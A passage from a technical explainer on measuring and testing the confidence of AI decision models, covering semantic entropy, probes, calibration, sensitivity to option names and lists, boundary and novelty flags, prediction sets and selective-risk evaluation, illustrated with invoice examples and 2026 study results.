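| Neither | 1 | No contract |

The six wordings have shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and an entropy of 1.70 nats. The three meanings have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

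If all six wordings had referred to the framework contract, the entropy of the wordings would still have been 1.70, but the semantic entropy would have been 0.

Another language model usually groups the answers by checking whether each of two answers implies the other. Ten different answers can require checking up to 45 pairs in both directions. The check can go wrong when it depends on facts outside the answers. A model without information about the contract numbers will treat "Contract 114" and "Contract 127" as separate meanings, which raises the semantic entropy in this example from 0.90 to 1.36.

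The more serious failure is a consistent mistake. A model that has learned something false may repeat it in all ten samples, giving a semantic entropy of 0. More samples won't reveal the error, because sampling only measures how much the model's answers vary.

### Training a probe

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the model's answer is right. To build one, a developer runs the model on questions with known answers, stores the activations from one layer at the end of each answer, and labels each answer right or wrong. With h for the stored list, the simplest probe is a logistic regression:

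probability of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b, which total only 1,025 numbers for a model with 1,024 activations per token, such as Qwen3-0.6B. Using the probe adds a single weighted sum to the computation for an answer, but it requires access to the model's internals, which hosted services rarely give.

Recent results for probes vary widely. The probe in the 2026 study by Alves and Vermeersch beat every other signal in their comparison but did much worse on other kinds of question, and the probes for conflicting facts in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* did little better than chance. A likely reason for such failures is that a probe can learn which topics the model often gets wrong, which predicts errors well on the training topics but not on new ones. Developers should hold out whole types of question for testing, because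 a random sample of the same questions would hide the problem.

### Training a model to give calibrated probabilities

The methods so far leave the language model as it is. A developer can also train the model itself to give better probabilities, using a penalty that is lowest on average when the model reports its true chance of being right. One such penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If the true chance is q and the model reports p, the expected penalty is

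q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the report, so the expected penalty is lowest when p = q. A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.7, and 0.30 if it reports 1. A reward for correct answers alone would be the same for both reports.

The developers of Laya, an open decision model, trained it by reinforcement learning with penalties of this kind. TypeSafe trains Jev with a method it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), the goal is good calibration, but the company has not published the details. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, argue that reinforcement learning is unnecessary when the right answers are known, because directly minimising the penalty leads to the same optimum with less noise.

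Geuter and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B on 261,561 decisions without reinforcement learning, using a standard logarithmic loss, and its score rose from 79.6 to 89.0. Most of the gain came from adjusting the model's internal weights, and training only the final readout added little or nothing. The comparison with Jev somewhat favours their model, because the program that generated part of the test also generated about a tenth of the training questions, though with different random seeds.

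Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. Rafe and Das compared several decision models with the language models they were developed from. Every decision model was better calibrated than its original language model on the office work, but worse calibrated when predicting which discussions would turn into attacks.

A built-in correction can also make calibration worse. Kev-9B comes with a fixed temperature that its developer chose using questions with few options. On a task with 150 intents, this temperature raised the model's calibration error from 0.051 to 0.377.

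### What a decision model does

A decision model offers one of these readouts through a fixed format. The caller sends a state, which is the text or record to judge, and one or more questions. Each question has a type, an instruction and usually a list of options with descriptions. The types that Jev introduced are:

- **Choice** picks one of several named options and returns a probability for each.
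- **Score** places the state on an ordered scale and returns a probability for each level.
- **Noul** is a yes/no question and returns one number, the probability of yes.

A single request could contain three questions about an invoice: whether to pay, hold or reject it (Choice), how risky it is on five levels (Score), and whether the amount matches the purchase order (Noul). *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) notes that the request fixes the possible answers, so a program can read the reply without code for handling malformed answers. Jev 1.14 added a fourth type, Box, which returns the coordinates of a rectangle around a target in an image.

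Most open models process each question in one forward pass, reading the input once and generating no text. Jev's architecture is unpublished. According to its documentation, Jev evaluates each question in isolation against the same state, but Rastogi (2026) notes in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* that the documentation doesn't specify whether the questions share a forward pass. The format is fast and cheap either way. Rafe and Das measured a median latency of 138 milliseconds for a request with five questions, at a price of $0.0079 per thousand decisions.

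The open models use different readouts to turn activations into option scores. Nimble reads the logits of option codes. Clef puts all the questions into one prompt and adds a network of about 27 million parameters to compare the options. The choice of base model matters much more for accuracy than the design of the readout. Rastogi trained five readouts on the same base model and the same data, and their accuracy ranged only from 81.3% to 82.0%. Replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter base model with a 4-billion-parameter one added 4 percentage points on familiar kinds of data and 11 on new kinds.

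Developers of decision models advertise that the answer is always one of the listed options. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* that the software ensures this by removing every other candidate before it computes the probabilities. The guarantee therefore holds whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Option names that override their descriptions

Each option has a short name and a description, and the two can conflict. Rafe and Das tested this with yes/no questions about the office work. In one version, the option named "yes" had the description that meant yes. In the other, they swapped the names but kept the descriptions and their order. A model that follows the descriptions should pick the same description both times.

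Jev switched to the other description on 50.5% of questions, whereas 1.3% of answers changed when Rafe and Das repeated the original request. Before the swap, a case whose right answer was "yes" got a higher probability than one whose right answer was "no" 89% of the time. After the swap, this happened 31% of the time, so the probabilities tended to put the cases in the wrong order, which raising the cut-off cannot fix.

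Neutral names prevented most of the changes in Jev's answers. When the names were digits or random letters, at most 2.8% of answers differed from those in the original version. Sun and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier test on 1,200 questions, where swapping yes and no changed 32.5% of Jev's answers and swapping 0 and 1 changed 2.1%.

Among the other models, the swap changed 91.3% of answers for Laya but only 4.2% to 6.5% for the four larger open decision models. For the language models, it changed 17.2% of answers for Gemma-4-31B and between 40% and 49% for Qwen3.6-27B and Mistral-Small-24B. Neutral names can also reduce accuracy. When Sun and colleagues replaced the original names with letters on questions with three to sixteen options, Laya's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 27.8%. A developer can run the swap test without knowing any right answers, because it only requires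 counting how many answers change.

### Changing the list of options

The probabilities also depend on which other options are on the list. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports that every option added to a Choice question changed Jev's odds between the right answer and its strongest rival by more than those odds varied between repeated runs. A paraphrase of an existing option took some of that option's probability.

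Adding an option that means the same as another can distort the margin. Suppose an invoice gets 0.52 for pay and 0.41 for hold, and someone adds "wait for approval", which means the same as hold. If the two wordings share the 0.41 equally, the runner-up drops to 0.205 and the margin rises from 0.11 to 0.315. The decision looks much safer, though nothing new is known about the invoice. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option removed the dependence on the list of options but lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points.

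Antunes and colleagues designed a model whose answers cannot depend on the order of the options. As it reads the request, the model processes each option using the state and the question but not the other options, and it gives all options the same position in the input. A later step compares the options without using their order. Adding an option can still affect the result through this comparison.

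Long lists of options cause another problem if a model cannot read them in full. The English version of Laya allows 192 tokens for the options. With 50 intents, the descriptions needed 302 tokens, so the software cut every option down to its meaningless name. Accuracy fell from 85.2% with 20 intents to 2.0% with 50, but Laya still returned a probability for every option. With 150 intents, the multilingual version was right 0.5% of the time. Its calibration error was only 0.031, because it spread its probability over all the options and its confidence was therefore about as low as its accuracy. That confidence couldn't help anyone find the few right answers.

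### A test with known probabilities

The true probability of a single case is usually unknown. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, avoided this problem by writing questions with exact answers. In one, a collection holds 800 objects called zor and 200 called nif, and the model judges the statement that a randomly drawn object is a zor, so the right probability is 0.8. The dataset, Sys1Cal-v1, has 92 problems in 365 versions, which present the same facts as prose, tables, counts or ratios. Porcedda put each version to Jev ten times as a Noul, a Choice and a Score question and averaged the results. For Score, he used ten levels from "completely false" to "completely true", gave them values from 0 to 1, and averaged those values, weighted by Jev's probabilities.

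| Question type | Average distance from the true probability | Average difference between equivalent versions |
|---|---|---|
| Noul | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Score | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Choice | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Given the same facts, the same model was about three times as far from the truth with a Choice question as with a Noul question. When the statement was more likely true than false, Choice tended to return a very high probability for "true".

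Porcedda suggests that Jev behaves as if it had a third answer, "uncertain", and removed it before returning the other two. If the hidden probabilities were 0.40 for true, 0.37 for uncertain and 0.23 for false, then dropping the middle one and renormalising would turn 0.40 into 0.63. He fitted a curve based on this idea to Jev's Score and Choice answers and used it to correct the Choice probabilities. The median agreement with the true probability, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.771 to 0.903. He fitted and tested the curve on the same problems, but the fit did not use the true probabilities. (The paper's abstract gives a larger improvement, to 0.978, but that figure comes from a more lenient score, which counts a range of probabilities as correct if it contains the true one.)

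As Porcedda acknowledges, the fit does not show that Jev has a hidden third answer. The results would look similar if Choice mainly reflected which option is the better pick. At a true probability of 0.8, "true" is clearly the better pick, so a model judging which option is better would return a number close to 1.

Sys1Cal is small and artificial, but the overconfidence also appears on real text. Rafe and Das measured a calibration error of 0.365 for Jev on the discussions that might turn into attacks, compared with only 0.033 on the office work. Jev was right on 56% of the discussions, and the top probability of a yes/no answer cannot be below 0.5, so an error that large is almost certainly due to overconfidence.

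## Flagging cases near a limit or outside the system's range

A boundary flag can warn that a case is near a limit or that it is unlike past cases, and the two are unrelated. Suppose company policy requires procurement review for invoices above $25,000, and an invoice in euros comes to $24,800 at today's exchange rate. The program has handled thousands of similar invoices, but a small change in the rate would change the right decision. A more exact figure would settle this case, but it would not help with the shipping agent's invoice for delays in port, which may be far from any limit but is unfamiliar.

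### Distance to the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a system switches from one option to another. For a linear score, the distance from a case to the boundary has an exact formula. Suppose the invoice program holds an invoice when

s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10

is above zero, and otherwise pays it. Here x₁ is the percentage by which the price exceeds the purchase order, and x₂ is the percentage by which the billed quantity exceeds the delivered quantity. An invoice with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.5 has a score of −2, so the program pays it.

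The shortest way to the boundary is in the direction of the weights, (3, 4). Each unit moved in that direction changes the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the distance is 2/5 = 0.4, and the nearest point on the boundary is (2.24, 0.82). In general,

distance = |s| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If only one of the figures can be wrong, the distance that matters is longer. The price excess would have to rise by 0.67 points, or the quantity excess by 0.5.

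If the program converts the score into a probability with the logistic function, the top probability depends only on |s|, so distance ranks cases in the same order. But distance is in the units of the inputs, so a developer can compare it with the inputs' likely error. Suppose each percentage has an independent standard error of 0.5. The score then has a standard error of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the boundary is 0.8 standard errors away. With normal errors and a flat prior, there is a 21% chance that exact figures would lead to the other option. With standard errors of 0.1, the chance is about 0.003%.

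With more than two options, the boundary between the chosen option i and each other option j is at a distance of (sᵢ − sⱼ)/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring option. A neural network's boundary is curved and has no such formula, so a developer has to search for it by changing the input.

### The flip test

A flip test repeats a decision with a changed input and records whether the choice changes. To test for a nearby limit, a developer changes the numbers by about as much as they could be wrong, for example by recalculating the invoice with the euro 1% higher and 1% lower. To test whether the choice depends on wording, the developer makes changes that should not matter, such as rephrasing an instruction.

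Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Fallback*, ran the second kind of test on four open decision models with about 4 billion parameters each. The models sorted short texts into 15 named categories or "Other", which covered all the remaining categories. The instructions described "Other" in two logically equivalent ways, either by listing the categories it covered or by excluding the 15 named ones. One model, JevK5, changed its choice between the two descriptions on a third of the 450 requests to a virtual assistant for which "Other" was the right answer. Its accuracy was nearly the same with both descriptions, at 57.3% and 59.1%, so comparing the averages would have hidden the problem.

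When two equivalent requests get different answers, at least one answer is wrong, so at least half of all answers in such pairs are wrong. Disagreement between the answers is therefore a strong warning of error.

An unchanged answer is weaker evidence than a changed one. If a random rewording would flip a decision 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five rewordings will all leave it unchanged. A model can also be consistently wrong. A developer should repeat the original request as well, because some hosted models occasionally give different answers to the same input.

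### A limit rule in code

Many limits are known numbers, such as an approval threshold or a contractual deadline. A program can then flag a case whenever

|q − L| ≤ k × u

where q is the measured quantity, L is the limit, u is the standard error of the measurement and k sets the width of the band. Suppose the exchange rate on the payment date adds a standard error of $250 to the invoice for $24,800. With k = 2, the program flags every such invoice between $24,500 and $25,500. At the edge of this band, there is a 2.3% chance that the true amount is on the other side of the limit, under the same assumptions as before. An invoice in dollars needs no band if its amount is exact.

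The rule needs no training data. It also doesn't depend on the model's confidence, which matters because models can be confidently wrong about cases near a limit.

The comparison itself should also be in code. Xie and colleagues gave the same four models estimates of the quality of a fast answer and a slow one, the extra cost of the slow one, and a rule for choosing between them. They then changed the weight on cost so that the right choice switched. No model chose correctly both before and after the change for any input, and two models always chose the fast answer. When the request included the calculated value of each choice, two of the four models chose correctly both times for every input, but another still did so for fewer than half.

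### Range checks in code

Some limits on a system's range are also known in advance. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes a program that answers questions from a company's database. Before asking a model for an answer, the program applies a set of rules and abstains if the question concerns a period that the data do not cover, a value that is missing from a closed list, or a concept with no matching metric or column. If a term matches two metrics, as "revenue" does, the program asks the user which one to use. In a trial, letting a 7-billion-parameter model choose the metric instead avoided a few unnecessary questions to the user but produced four times as many false successes when the user's question really was ambiguous.

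*Never the Number* (2026) proposes a stricter check, in which the system answers only requests on a list written by someone who knows the data. Such a list excludes every request its author did not foresee, even reasonable ones. The system therefore has to disclose what it can do, for example by showing the nearest requests on the list, or pass the case to a person.

Code can also check whether the input is too long. *Decision 1.0* (2026) describes open decision models that reject requests longer than 1,024 or 16,384 tokens, depending on the type of model. Rejecting a long request is safer than cutting off the option descriptions, as Laya's software does.

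### Novelty scores

A developer can't list every way in which a case might be unfamiliar. A novelty score measures how far a new case is from the training cases as a group. Looking at each feature separately is not enough. Suppose an invoice's amount is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its number of lines is 1.5 below. Neither value is unusual, but if the two features have a correlation of 0.9, the combination is very rare. The Mahalanobis distance, D, takes the correlation ρ into account. For two features x and y, measured in standard deviations from their averages,

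D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

This invoice has D = 6.7, while one that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both features has D = 1.5. For text, a developer can apply the same idea to the model's internal activations or measure the distance to the most similar training examples.

The developer can set the cut-off at, say, the 95th percentile of scores for familiar cases that were not used in training. About 5% of familiar cases will then be flagged falsely. Setting the cut-off this way requires no unfamiliar examples, but the developer needs some to measure how many unfamiliar cases the flag catches. Novelty is also an imperfect sign of error, since an unfamiliar case can be easy and a familiar one hard.

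The top probability can serve as a crude novelty score, but the linear rule above shows how it can fail. An invoice with x₁ = 20 and x₂ = 10 has a score of 90, which gives "hold" a probability of almost 1, even if no excess in the training data was above 5%. The top probability rises with distance from the boundary, whether or not the training data included similar inputs.

In practice, the top probability often does better than this example suggests. Rafe and Das measured how well it separated 600 in-scope messages, which matched one of the assistant's 150 intents, from 200 out-of-scope messages, which matched none. The AUROC, here the chance that a random in-scope message gets a higher top probability than a random out-of-scope one, was 0.921 for Jev and 0.933 for Kev-9B, but only 0.600 for Qwen3-14B's stated probabilities. A conventional classifier trained on these intents reached 0.989.

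### Disagreement among several models

Another way to detect unfamiliar cases is to ask several separately trained models and compare their answers. Averaging their probabilities discards the information a developer needs. Suppose four models judge whether to pay or hold an invoice:

| Probability of "pay" from each model | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
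| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The average is 50/50 in every row, so its top probability, margin and entropy are the same throughout. The last column subtracts the average entropy of the individual models from the entropy of their average. The result, in nats, is how much information about the answer we would gain by learning which model produced it. In the first row, every model gives 50/50, so learning which one was used adds nothing. In the last row, each model gives one answer a probability of 1, so the answer depends entirely on which model the company uses.

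The first row would be expected for the ambiguous consulting invoice. The last row is more typical of an unfamiliar case, where the training data did not determine the answer and each model extrapolated differently. If the averages are calibrated, both decisions have a 50% chance of being wrong, so the disagreement between models is more useful for choosing a remedy than for estimating the risk.

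Disagreement can't exceed the logarithm of the number of models or of the number of options, whichever is smaller. Four models that are each certain of a different option have a disagreement of ln 4, or about 1.39. Disagreement can be low even when a case is unfamiliar, because models trained on similar data may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### An explicit "none of these" option

A decision model divides all the probability among the listed options, so an option that fits poorly can get a high probability just because the others fit even worse. For example, logits of −4, −7 and −8 give the first option a probability of 0.94.

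Antunes and colleagues included two remedies in their design. One is to calculate each option's fitness independently of the others, so that the model can abstain when even the highest fitness is below a threshold. A score of −4, put through the logistic function on its own, gives a fitness of only 0.02. The other is a "none of these" option at each step as the model routes a document through an organisation. At the top level, choosing it means the document doesn't concern the organisation. Further down, it means the document belongs to this department but to none of its units.

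Rafe and Das's results show why an out-of-scope option is worth testing. They first used separate messages to set a cut-off on the top probability, aiming to keep errors among accepted in-scope messages near 5%. At this cut-off, Jev accepted 31% of the out-of-scope messages. When they added an out-of-scope option and reset the cut-off in the same way, that share fell to 19.5%, while Jev still accepted about 92% of the in-scope messages.

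| Model | Out-of-scope accepted, no option | Out-of-scope accepted, with option | In-scope accepted, with option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 31.0% | 19.5% | 92.5% |
| Kev-9B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 61.0% |
| Nimble-9B | 3.0% | 3.0% | 65.7% |
| decider-2b | 15.5% | 14.0% | 76.2% |
| this-that-model-1.0 | 25.5% | 18.5% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, codes | 16.5% | 3.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, stated | 33.0% | 17.0% | 94.5% |
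| Gemma-4-31B, codes | 65.5% | 21.0% | 97.2% |

Much of the spread probably comes from how strict each model's cut-off is. Gemma makes so few in-scope errors that it can accept nearly every message and keep its error rate near 5%. Kev-9B makes more errors and needs a strict cut-off, which rejects almost all out-of-scope messages but also 39% of in-scope ones. A cut-off chosen for errors on familiar cases therefore gives no control over unfamiliar ones.

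The models also differ in how often they choose the option. Qwen3.6-27B's codes chose it for 86% of the out-of-scope messages, Jev for 58.5% and decider-2b for 13%. Deußer and colleagues got 77.6% for Jev. Rafe and Das think the difference may come from the wording or the share of out-of-scope messages. Their own estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% interval for Jev's acceptance of out-of-scope messages of 14% to 50% without the option and 7% to 31% with it.

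Suppose one in five messages is out of scope. Without the option, Jev would accept about 736 in-scope messages out of every 1,000 messages received, with 37 errors, and 62 out-of-scope messages, all of them errors. The error rate among accepted messages would be about 12%, more than twice the intended 5%. With the option, it would be about 10%. The rate depends on the share of messages that are out of scope, so tests of such a system should report errors on in-scope messages separately from accepted out-of-scope messages.

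### When "none of these" fails

A model may choose the right answer when it is listed but still choose a wrong one when it is missing. In *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, Zhong, Li and Lai (2026) gave Jev simple sums with three possible results and the option "None". Jev chose the right result 99% of the time when it was listed, but chose "None" only 7% of the time when it was not. For 674 + 27 − 60, which is 641, the options were 642, 639, 644 and "None", and Jev chose 639.

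The same problem could affect a program that matches a payment to open invoices and has to reject them all if none has the right balance. Jev rejected only 24% of the lists in which a purchase total was missing. But it made no errors on 64 questions about refund policy, whether or not the right answer was listed, so the failure depends on the task. When Zhong and colleagues gave Jev the result of the sum, it rejected every list without the right answer. When they asked a separate yes/no question about each candidate, it rejected all three candidates on 99% of those lists.

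An easier remedy is to reject the list whenever "None" gets at least a certain probability, even if another option gets more. With a cut-off chosen on separate problems, this rule raised correct rejections from 7% to 79%, while accuracy on lists that contained the right answer fell only from 99% to 97%.

Models can also fail to choose "Other" when it is the right answer, even for categories they can identify. In the test by Xie and colleagues, one model, Intern, correctly classified 329 of 500 questions when every category had its own option. On those 329, it was right 97.9% of the time when a shorter list still included the category, but 23.1% of the time when the category fell under "Other", which was described by exclusion.

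Describing "Other" by listing its categories raised accuracy for all four models on this set of questions, but lowered one model's accuracy on the assistant's requests. A more dependable approach is to ask the model only for the category and have code decide whether it belongs under "Other". For Intern, this raised the share of questions handled correctly both when they had their own option and when they did not from 21.0% to 65.8%.

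The share of out-of-scope cases may also change after deployment. Antunes and colleagues correct for this by adjusting the odds of "none of these". Suppose "none of these" is the right answer in 25% of the calibration cases but only 5% of cases after deployment. Its prior odds fall from 1/3 to 1/19, so the program multiplies its odds in each case by 3/19, and a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.14. The correction works only if the company knows the new share.

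### Prediction sets

A program can return a prediction set instead of a single option. This is a list of options built to contain the right one at a chosen long-run rate. The conformal method can build these sets with any model that scores each option, but it needs a sample of labelled cases held out from training.

Suppose there are 19 labelled invoices and the target is 90%. For each invoice, the developer calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the program gave to the right option, so a high score means the program did badly. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, rounding up if the result is not a whole number. If that score is 0.70, the prediction set for a new invoice contains every option with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 0.30.

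| | Pay, hold, reject | Prediction set | Chance that "pay" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice A | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | Pay, hold | 50% |
| Invoice B | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | Pay | 50% |

The guarantee assumes that the 19 labelled invoices and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new invoice's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when all the scores are sorted. If there are no ties, it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of falling in one of the first 18 positions, and the set contains the right option in exactly those cases. This rate holds even if the program's probabilities are poorly calibrated, but poor probabilities make the sets larger or less informative.

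The size of a set does not measure the chance of error in a single case. If the program is calibrated, paying is equally risky for both invoices in the table, yet B's set contains only one option, so a rule that pays whenever the set has one option would pay B without review. A's set is larger because one other option has most of the remaining probability, while B's two other options each fall below the cut-off. The 90% does not apply to B, whose set has only a 50% chance of containing the right option, compared with 95% for A's.

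The rate is an average, so it can hide large differences between groups. If 80% of invoices are routine and their sets contain the right option 98% of the time, while the sets for the other invoices contain it only 58% of the time, the overall rate is still 90%.

The average also covers different samples of labelled cases. With 19 cases, an unlucky sample can make the cut-off too strict, and there is about an 8% chance that the resulting sets will contain the right option less than 80% of the time. With 999 cases, the long-run rate would typically be within about one percentage point of 90%. With fewer than nine, the required position would be beyond the end of the list, so the set would have to include every option.

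Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet. If the company starts receiving invoices from shipping agents after it has labelled its sample, the 90% no longer applies. Antunes and colleagues note that synthetic calibration data can't satisfy the condition either, so these methods are suited to systems for which the developer has real labelled cases from actual use. A set also can't contain an answer that isn't on the list of options.

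## Testing whether the signal separates errors from correct decisions

To test whether one of these signals finds errors in a particular task, a developer needs a sample of decisions with known right answers. The developer ranks the decisions by the signal and computes the AUROC, the error rate at each level of coverage, and the calibration error. Coverage is the share of decisions the system acts on without review, and the error rate among those decisions is the *selective risk*.

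### Collecting the decisions

The sample should come from the real task, with the option names, instructions and model version that the company will use, because a change in any of them can shift the probabilities. If the company stores every option's probability unrounded, it can use the same sample to test the margin and the entropy as well as the top probability.

The choice of cases should not depend on the signal. In *PyMETA*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a small model, CodeBERT, to predict the first error that a student's Python program would produce. For 97 programs, experts then repaired one error at a time and reran the program to find any others. CodeBERT's average entropy was 0.25 when the experts had found the error it named and 0.84 when they had not. But the sample consisted of 40 known mistakes and the 60 predictions with the highest entropy (three programs were in both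 groups), so, as Tang and colleagues note, it can't show how entropy relates to errors across all programs. Similarly, a company that checks only flagged invoices learns how many flags were justified, but not how many errors went unflagged.

The developer also has to decide which answers count as correct. In half of the 40 known mistakes, CodeBERT had named a real error that appeared only after the experts repaired an earlier one. A test that accepts only the first error counts these answers as wrong, although a teacher might find them useful.

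A large sample can give a less precise estimate than its size suggests if many of its decisions come from the same source. In *Chinese Decision*, Yan and Guo (2026) tested a family of decision models on 96,922 general-knowledge decisions, many of them derived from the same source records. When they resampled whole records instead of single decisions, the standard error of the accuracy was 4.2 to 4.6 times as large. The accuracy estimate was therefore about as precise as one from 5,000 independent decisions. If many test invoices come from the same supplier, the developer should resample by supplier when estimating the standard error.

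### Ten decisions ranked by confidence

Suppose the invoice program makes ten decisions and gets three wrong. For each row, the last column gives the error rate if the program acts on that decision and all those above it.

| Rank | Top probability | Outcome | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | Right | 0% |
| 2 | 0.92 | Right | 0% |
| 3 | 0.88 | Right | 0% |
| 4 | 0.84 | Wrong | 25% |
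| 5 | 0.80 | Right | 20% |
| 6 | 0.62 | Right | 17% |
| 7 | 0.58 | Right | 14% |
| 8 | 0.52 | Wrong | 25% |
| 9 | 0.46 | Wrong | 33% |
| 10 | 0.42 | Right | 30% |

Seven right decisions and three wrong ones form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong decision. The wrong decision at rank 4 has three right ones above it, and those at ranks 8 and 9 have six each. The signal puts 15 of the 21 pairs in the correct order, so the AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71.

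The last column gives the points on the curve of selective risk against coverage. Acting on all ten decisions gives an error rate of 30%, and acting on the top five gives 20%. If errors must stay under 5%, the program can act only on the top three.

The average of the last column, 0.164, is the area under this curve. A random order would give 0.30 on average. A perfect order, with the three errors at the bottom, would give 0.065, so the excess is about 0.10. Subtracting the perfect value removes much of the effect of accuracy, which helps when comparing models with different numbers of errors.

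The calibration error depends on how the developer groups the decisions. The average top probability is 0.70 and 70% of the decisions are right, so with a single group the calibration error is 0. With two groups of five, the upper group has an average probability of 0.88 and an accuracy of 80%, the lower group has 0.52 and 60%, and the calibration error is 0.08. If every decision is its own group, the calibration error is 0.36. Deußer and colleagues use 15 groups of equal width, as do Yan and Guo, so their results at least use the same grouping.

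Ten decisions are enough to explain the measures but far too few for a real test. If the decision at rank 4 had been right, the AUROC would have been 0.88. Three right decisions in a row are also weak evidence of an error rate below 5%, because a program that is wrong 30% of the time would get all three right in 34% of such tests.

### Equal AUROC, different errors at the top

The AUROC gives every pair the same weight, but a company that acts only on confident decisions depends on the top of the ranking. Each of these orders of ten decisions has an AUROC of 15/21:

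| Ranks of the three errors | AUROC | Error rate at half coverage | Decisions accepted before the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 9 | 0.71 | 20% | 3 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 0.71 | 0% | 5 |
| 2, 9, 10 | 0.71 | 20% | 1 |

Real models show similar differences. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, gave 13 decision models 1,273 exam questions with four options each. The AUROC ranged from 0.766 to 0.901. Among answers with a top probability of at least 0.90, the error rate ranged from 1.7% to 12.8%. Seven of the models were:

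| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Share of answers at 0.90 or above | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 88.3% | 0.901 | 69% | 1.7% |
| Clef | 84.8% | 0.865 | 65% | 3.4% |
| Mercury Decide | 85.2% | 0.865 | 82% | 7.4% |
| Solar Decide | 82.6% | 0.811 | 80% | 10.8% |
| Solar Decide Flash | 72.9% | 0.791 | 59% | 12.8% |
| Kev 4B | 67.7% | 0.784 | 16% | 3.0% |
| Clef Flash | 73.7% | 0.766 | 38% | 9.7% |

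Clef and Mercury Decide have the same AUROC, but Mercury Decide's confident answers are wrong more than twice as often. Kev 4B has the lowest accuracy of all 13 models and a lower AUROC than Solar Decide, yet its confident answers are wrong much less often than Solar Decide's. Part of the reason is that Kev 4B rarely gives an answer a probability of 0.90 or more, whereas Solar Decide does so for four answers in five. Comparing models at the same coverage would remove this effect, but the effect remains for a company that switches models and keeps its old cut-off. Among confident answers, the average probability was 0.98 for both Jev and Solar Decide, but 98.3% of Jev's answers were right, compared with 89.2% of Solar Decide's.

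Freyer and colleagues also report the average Brier score, which combines accuracy, calibration and ranking in one number. A model can therefore score well even if its probabilities don't separate errors from correct answers. For example, a model with Jev's accuracy that gave every answer a probability of 0.883 would score 0.103, better than eight of the 13 models, although a constant probability can't rank answers.

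A single run also doesn't show how much a model's probabilities vary between runs. Jev gave the same answer in all three runs on 98.1% of the questions, but exactly the same probability for that answer on only 45%. The average change between two runs was about 0.015, which matters mainly for cases near a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.90, for example, an answer with a probability of 0.91 in one run and 0.89 in the next would skip review the first time but not the second. Four of the other models returned identical probabilities every time.

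### How much withholding doubtful answers helps

Deußer and colleagues ran the largest test of Jev's confidence, using 37 public datasets with tasks ranging from sorting bank customers' messages to scoring summaries. They wrote one request template for each dataset, fixed it before the test, and gave Jev no example answers. The 346,009 requests cost less than $10.

For choice questions, they ranked the answers in each dataset by Jev's confidence and measured accuracy in the more confident half, which is the half the system acts on. The last column is calculated from their figures. A random ranking would leave 50% of the errors in the more confident half.

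| Dataset | Task | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, confident half | Errors left in that half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIB-200 | Topic, in 205 languages | 81.5% | 98.2% | 5% |
| Banking77 | 77 intents of bank customers | 79.7% | 96.3% | 9% |
| ANLI | Whether a statement follows from a text | 73.9% | 86.9% | 25% |
| Emotion | Six emotions | 58.5% | 73.3% | 32% |

A bank could act on half the messages in Banking77 with an error rate of 3.7%, but the same policy on Emotion would give an error rate of 26.7%. Some of the errors on Emotion may not be Jev's, because the dataset's labels come from hashtags and are unreliable. A confident, correct answer counts as a confident error if its label is wrong. So a developer should have someone recheck the labels of the most confident errors before rejecting a signal.

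Ordinary language models can provide similarly useful confidence scores. Deußer and colleagues gave the same requests to Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B and read the probabilities of the option codes. On the half of requests where it was most confident, Qwen was right 94.5% of the time on Banking77 and 88.0% on ANLI, close to Jev's results. Gemma was right only 63.2% of the time on its most confident half of ANLI.

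### What a pooled calibration error hides

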